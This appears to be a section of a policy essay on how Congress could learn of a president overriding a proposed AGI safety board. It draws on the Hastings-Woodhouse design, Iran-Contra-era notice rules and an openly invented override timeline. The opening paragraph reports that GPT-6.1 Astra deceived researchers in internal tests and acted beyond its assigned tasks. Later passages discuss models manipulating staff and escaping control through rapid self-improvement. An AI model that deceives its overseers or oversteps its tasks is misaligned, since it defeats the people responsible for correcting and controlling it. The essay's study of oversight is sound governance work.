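Companies already make decisions that resemble a safety veto. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. If OpenAI's leaders had released the model anyway, no federal notice law in this history would have required anyone to tell Congress. The decision concerned public release, and a company can keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it.

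The government has its own process for testing frontier models and keeps the rules secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had finished a voluntary testing framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents. The group's own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the framework has no basis in legislation and no oversight from Congress. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, but in November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key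 documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Members of Congress have had to ask for information. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that in September Schumer sought a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators wrote to officials about the industry's influence on the framework. Officials can leave such letters unanswered, as Cheney did with Rockefeller's in 2003. If government testers advised holding back a model and the White House let it go ahead, Congress might not learn of the advice or the decision.

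### The Hastings-Woodhouse design

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) probably contains the most detailed public design for a safety veto in a government project. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and took no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. The idea has official support from a commission that advises Congress on China, which called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

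Under the design, Congress would create by law a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. The board would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether it could use a finished model for particular kinds of research. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members much as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, are appointed. That board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no party may hold more than three seats. But the nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject.

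The AGI board would vote at a series of checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the main stage of training a model
- after pre-training, before the further training that shapes the model's behavior
- before the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up research
- before the project gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If that meant four votes out of five, two members could block a model that the other three thought safe, and a president who wanted to override them would surely point this out.

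Any member of a technical team could also halt a training run immediately through a designated contact, who would not interact with the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the report would reach the board and a senior executive official within several more hours. If nobody had resolved the problem by then, the board would decide whether to resume the run.

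Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board that required a full safety case would often refuse permission, so a president in a hurry would have many occasions to overrule it.

### What the design leaves out

The design lets the president order an immediate halt to training, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. It does not let the president restart a run or deploy a model that the board has blocked. On a literal reading, the board's decision would be final, and an override would break the law that created the board.

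That would not necessarily stop a president. Reagan's lawyers argued that the Constitution let him keep covert action from Congress, and a later president could claim similar authority to overrule a board. Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others, but admits that the two cannot be clearly separated. A president who thought China was close to AGI would see the board's refusal as a strategic decision made by unelected people.

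Congress could anticipate this by writing an override into the law and attaching conditions, including notice. The president would then have a lawful way to go ahead and a reason to meet the conditions. But an override with a procedure might be easier to use than one that required breaking the law.

The design also has no channel for telling Congress about a veto or an override. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected executive officials, and the project's audit and risk monitoring teams. Urgent warnings could reach the president through a system like CRITIC, which the government uses for critical intelligence. Congress might eventually hear something from an inspector general. If the project were a defense contract, for example, it could fall under the Pentagon's inspector general. The defense secretary sends that office's findings to Congress twice a year, so an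 override early in one reporting period could go unreported for six months. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that the office has the technical expertise to judge an override.

### A select committee and a steering committee

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh proposes a two-year joint select committee on AGI, made up of a few well-informed members of both chambers. It could subpoena the leaders of AI companies, and it would have its own specialist staff and access to classified information. Marsh argues that the existing science and commerce committees are too large and busy, and that few members of Congress understand AGI. Most of the project's employees tentatively agree with the post, but it is not the group's official position.

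Marsh wants the committee to investigate how fast AI might advance, not to receive notices of overrides. But the committee would give Congress people who could understand such a notice. The joint committee that followed the nuclear program lasted about thirty years, while a two-year committee could expire before a government project reached its first difficult checkpoint.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. Its co-chairs are to be the deputy secretary of defense, who can waive the autonomous weapons review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is one of the reviewers. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, on how the Pentagon should evaluate and govern advanced AI, including systems that approach AGI, and on rivals' progress. Basumallik and colleagues found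 no public sign that the committee existed as of June 30, 2026, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months.

The report must cover guardrails that "maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse." It could specify who may overrule a safety objection and whom that person must tell, but the law does not explicitly require this.

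Another part of the same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems used solely for research or testing. An AGI model that only the project's own researchers used could escape the requirement on both grounds.

### An override on day 1

None of the notice laws in this history clearly covers an AGI override. Running a model on American computers is not covert action or hostilities, and it needs no waiver of the weapons review. The closest existing duty is that intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees informed of their significant activities, which would apply if such an agency ran the project.

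Suppose that Congress had created a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, let the president override it, and adopted one of five rules on notice. The following timeline is invented:

- **Day 0:** The project asks to use a new model for its own research. Only two of the board's five members vote in favor, so the board blocks it. The technical teams, the risk monitors and a few senior officials know.
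- **Day 1:** The president signs an order allowing the deployment and any later steps. The project switches the model on as soon as the notice rule permits.
- **Day 20:** The project gives the model access to more systems.
- **Day 60:** The project begins training a successor that the model helped to design.

The table assumes that the president obeys each rule:

| Rule | Who in Congress knows, and when | What they learn | What can still be stopped |
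|---|---|---|---|
| "Timely fashion" as the Justice Department read it in 1986 | Nobody until the president thinks disclosure would do no harm; day 291 if the silence lasts as long as Reagan's after his January 1986 finding | The president's account | Only work on later models |
| Gang of Eight notice | The eight leaders, on day 1, before the model starts | What officials tell them | All three steps, if the president changes course |
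| Notice within 30 days | The defense committees, by day 31 | Written reasons, a description of the model and the expected duration | Training of the successor, and further use of the model |
| Notice within five days | The defense committees, by day 6 | The same, with test results and a signed certification | The wider access and the successor, and further use of the model |
| No effect until the board has notified Congress | The committees named in the law, on day 1 or 2, before the model starts | The board's own objections and the risk estimates | All three steps |

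The 1986 reading would suit an AI model even less than it suited the Iran arms sales. The sales had to end at some point, but the project could use a model and its successors indefinitely. The president could always say that rivals would benefit from knowing, and so might never have to give notice.

Gang of Eight notice would come early enough, but the eight could do little with it. The president could telephone them an hour before the model started, and they would hear the board's objections from the people who had overruled it. They might still change the president's mind, as Pelosi seems to have done over the plan to influence Iraq's election. If the rules added in 2010 applied, other members of the intelligence committees would get only a general description at first and might have to wait until day 181 for full access or an explanation of why they could not have it. A president who preferred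 to tell nobody in Congress beforehand could use the 1980 Act's last tier, which requires notice only "in a timely fashion" and so would again leave unclear how long the president could wait.

With a 30-day deadline, the committees would learn of the override after the model had been in use for a month, and 11 days after the project had widened the model's access. They would then have 29 days before training of the successor began. In that time they could question board members and threaten the project's budget, but probably not pass a law. The Senate took about five months after Ford's finding to vote to cut off money for Angola. A notice modeled on section 1061 also might not mention the wider access, because the section requires no update after the first notice.

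Under a five-day rule, the committees would know about the override two weeks before the project widened the model's access. If Congress also copied the clause on substantial changes from Slotkin's bill, the new access would require a second notice by day 25. The main weakness is that the model would already be running during the first five days.

The last rule changes who sends the notice and when the override takes legal effect. The board would send its reasons directly to Congress, so members would not depend on the officials who had overruled it, the way they depended on Casey in 1986. Project staff could also check for the notice, so an engineer told to switch the model on could ask to see it first. In 1985 McMahon could insist on a finding because the law made one a condition of covert action, but nobody at the CIA could insist on notice to Congress in the same way.

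The law would have to prevent a board that opposed the model from vetoing it a second time by withholding the notice, and prevent the president from dismissing members to keep them from sending it. It could set a deadline of perhaps 24 hours and let any board member, including those who had voted for the model, send the notice alone. It would also need a waiting period, or the project could start the model minutes after the notice arrived, before Congress could react. Gillibrand's bill would allow 15 days before a high-consequence system went into operation.

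### How an override differs from a covert action

Late notice could be much worse for an AGI project than for a covert action. Congress could still hold hearings and pass a new law after the Iran-Contra affair became public. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that losing control of an AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, and could happen before training ended. In the fastest scenario, which she calls speculative but not thoroughly refuted, a system would improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Only notice before deployment could help in that case. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. The survey shows that some people in government have this fear, but not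 how widely officials share it.

But many overrides would probably cause no immediate disaster. The board would often refuse because nobody could prove a model safe, not because anyone had shown it was dangerous. If a first override did no harm, notice of it on day 31 would still warn Congress before the next one.

Members of Congress would also find an override harder to judge than a sale of missiles. Rockefeller could not fully evaluate the NSA's surveillance program without a lawyer or a technician, and an AI model is harder to evaluate. Marsh thinks members need to understand how companies train AI and why controlling it may be hard, but says few do. A report that a model had failed a test for deception might mean little to a party leader with no expert to consult.

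The veto would make the judgment easier. Members could ask why the president had rejected the advice of a board that Congress created to give it, without having to decide whether the model was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the risk monitoring team to estimate the probability of each kind of disaster at every checkpoint, and those estimates would help too. A member who learned that the team had put the risk of losing control at, say, 5% would have a clear objection to raise. But the estimate might be poor, since experts disagree widely about such risks and have no established method for forecasting them.

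An override would be harder to hide from the project's own staff. Many of them would know that the board had blocked the model and would then see their colleagues using it. A president planning an override would have to consider how many engineers might be ready to resign, as senior officials were over the surveillance program in 2004.

But knowing about an override does not make it safe to report. Hastings-Woodhouse found that it is legally unsettled whether whistleblower protection covers the internal dissent channels that some agencies run. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger," which would be hard to prove for an AI risk that experts dispute. Reports through the proposed dissent channel would also go to a panel inside the project, not to Congress. Fewer people would be in a position to notice an override if the project limited the model to a small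 team or if AI systems took over more of the research.

A veto would also leave better records than a finding does. Poindexter destroyed the only signed copy of the December 1985 finding. A board would have the safety case, the risk estimates, a recorded vote and its members' reasons. If a president tore up the override order, the board could still show that it had used its veto.

A president who wanted to avoid the record could try to keep the board from voting. In November 2026 officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which appears to be the same body under its earlier name, as an obvious source of experts for the board. If board members took informal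 guidance from the White House, they might never block a model that the president wanted. A board could also lack the staff to examine a safety case. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

Without a veto, there would be no override to report, just as section 1061 requires no notice without a waiver. Congress could partly address this by requiring the board to report every checkpoint vote and any case in which the project went ahead without a vote.

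### Leaks, emergencies and presidential power

The most serious objection to early notice is that rivals might learn of it. News that the United States had a model its own safety board considered too dangerous would reveal how far the project had advanced, and might encourage a rival to steal the model or attack the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to prepare for threats from nuclear-armed states that believe the United States is close to a decisive advantage.

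Yet she also advises the United States to tell China if the project pauses because of a credible catastrophic risk, and ideally to show evidence of the dangerous capabilities. If officials could safely give China that information, they could hardly justify withholding it from congressional committees. This argument is weaker for an override, because news of a pause might reassure China, while from news of an override it would learn that the United States was going ahead despite the danger. Congress could limit the risk by having a classified notice sent to only a few committees, without technical details that would help someone copy the model.

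Marsh worries that a race with China would make it easier for leaders to claim that they need exclusive access to the models and that transparency would slow the country down. Such claims would also help a president hide a reckless decision, so Marsh thinks a diverse body such as Congress should have access to AGI development.

Defenders of presidential discretion can also point to emergencies. If a rival were about to deploy AGI, or the country needed the model to stop a cyberattack, waiting could be harmful, as in Colby's example of the urgent cable. But sending a notice the board has already written takes little time. State Department drills aim to deliver simulated CRITIC messages in under ten minutes. A waiting period would cause more delay, so Congress could let the president skip it in an emergency but still require notice before the override.

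Congress should also be able to test the claim of an emergency. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had led the project to develop the bomb incautiously. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the analysts who track China's progress to work separately from the teams building AGI, so that nobody exaggerates the threat to justify going faster. The memorandum behind the 1986 Iran finding relied on Israeli fears, which American assessments contradicted. Committees that received both the board's objection and the intelligence on China could spot a similar mismatch before the project switched the model on.

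Presidents would also object on constitutional grounds. They could argue that a law cannot delay a commander in chief's order until a board has sent a letter, and that Cooper's 1986 opinion on the timing of notice extends to a military AGI project.

Congress would have a better case for requiring notice here than it had over Iran. Cooper's argument rested on the president's power over secret diplomacy and intelligence, and training a model in an American data center is neither. Congress would have created the board and paid for the project, and it could make notice a condition of spending. The 1983 Supreme Court ruling against legislative vetoes would not be an obstacle, because it left room for laws that make officials report to Congress and wait before acting, and the board's notice would give Congress no vote.

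A president could still ignore the condition and order the project to go ahead, much as the Obama administration broke a spending ban when it carried out the Bergdahl exchange. But the administration needed cooperation only from officials who already supported the exchange. An AGI project would need engineers to run a model that its safety board had rejected, under an order that was unlawful because the required notice had not been given.
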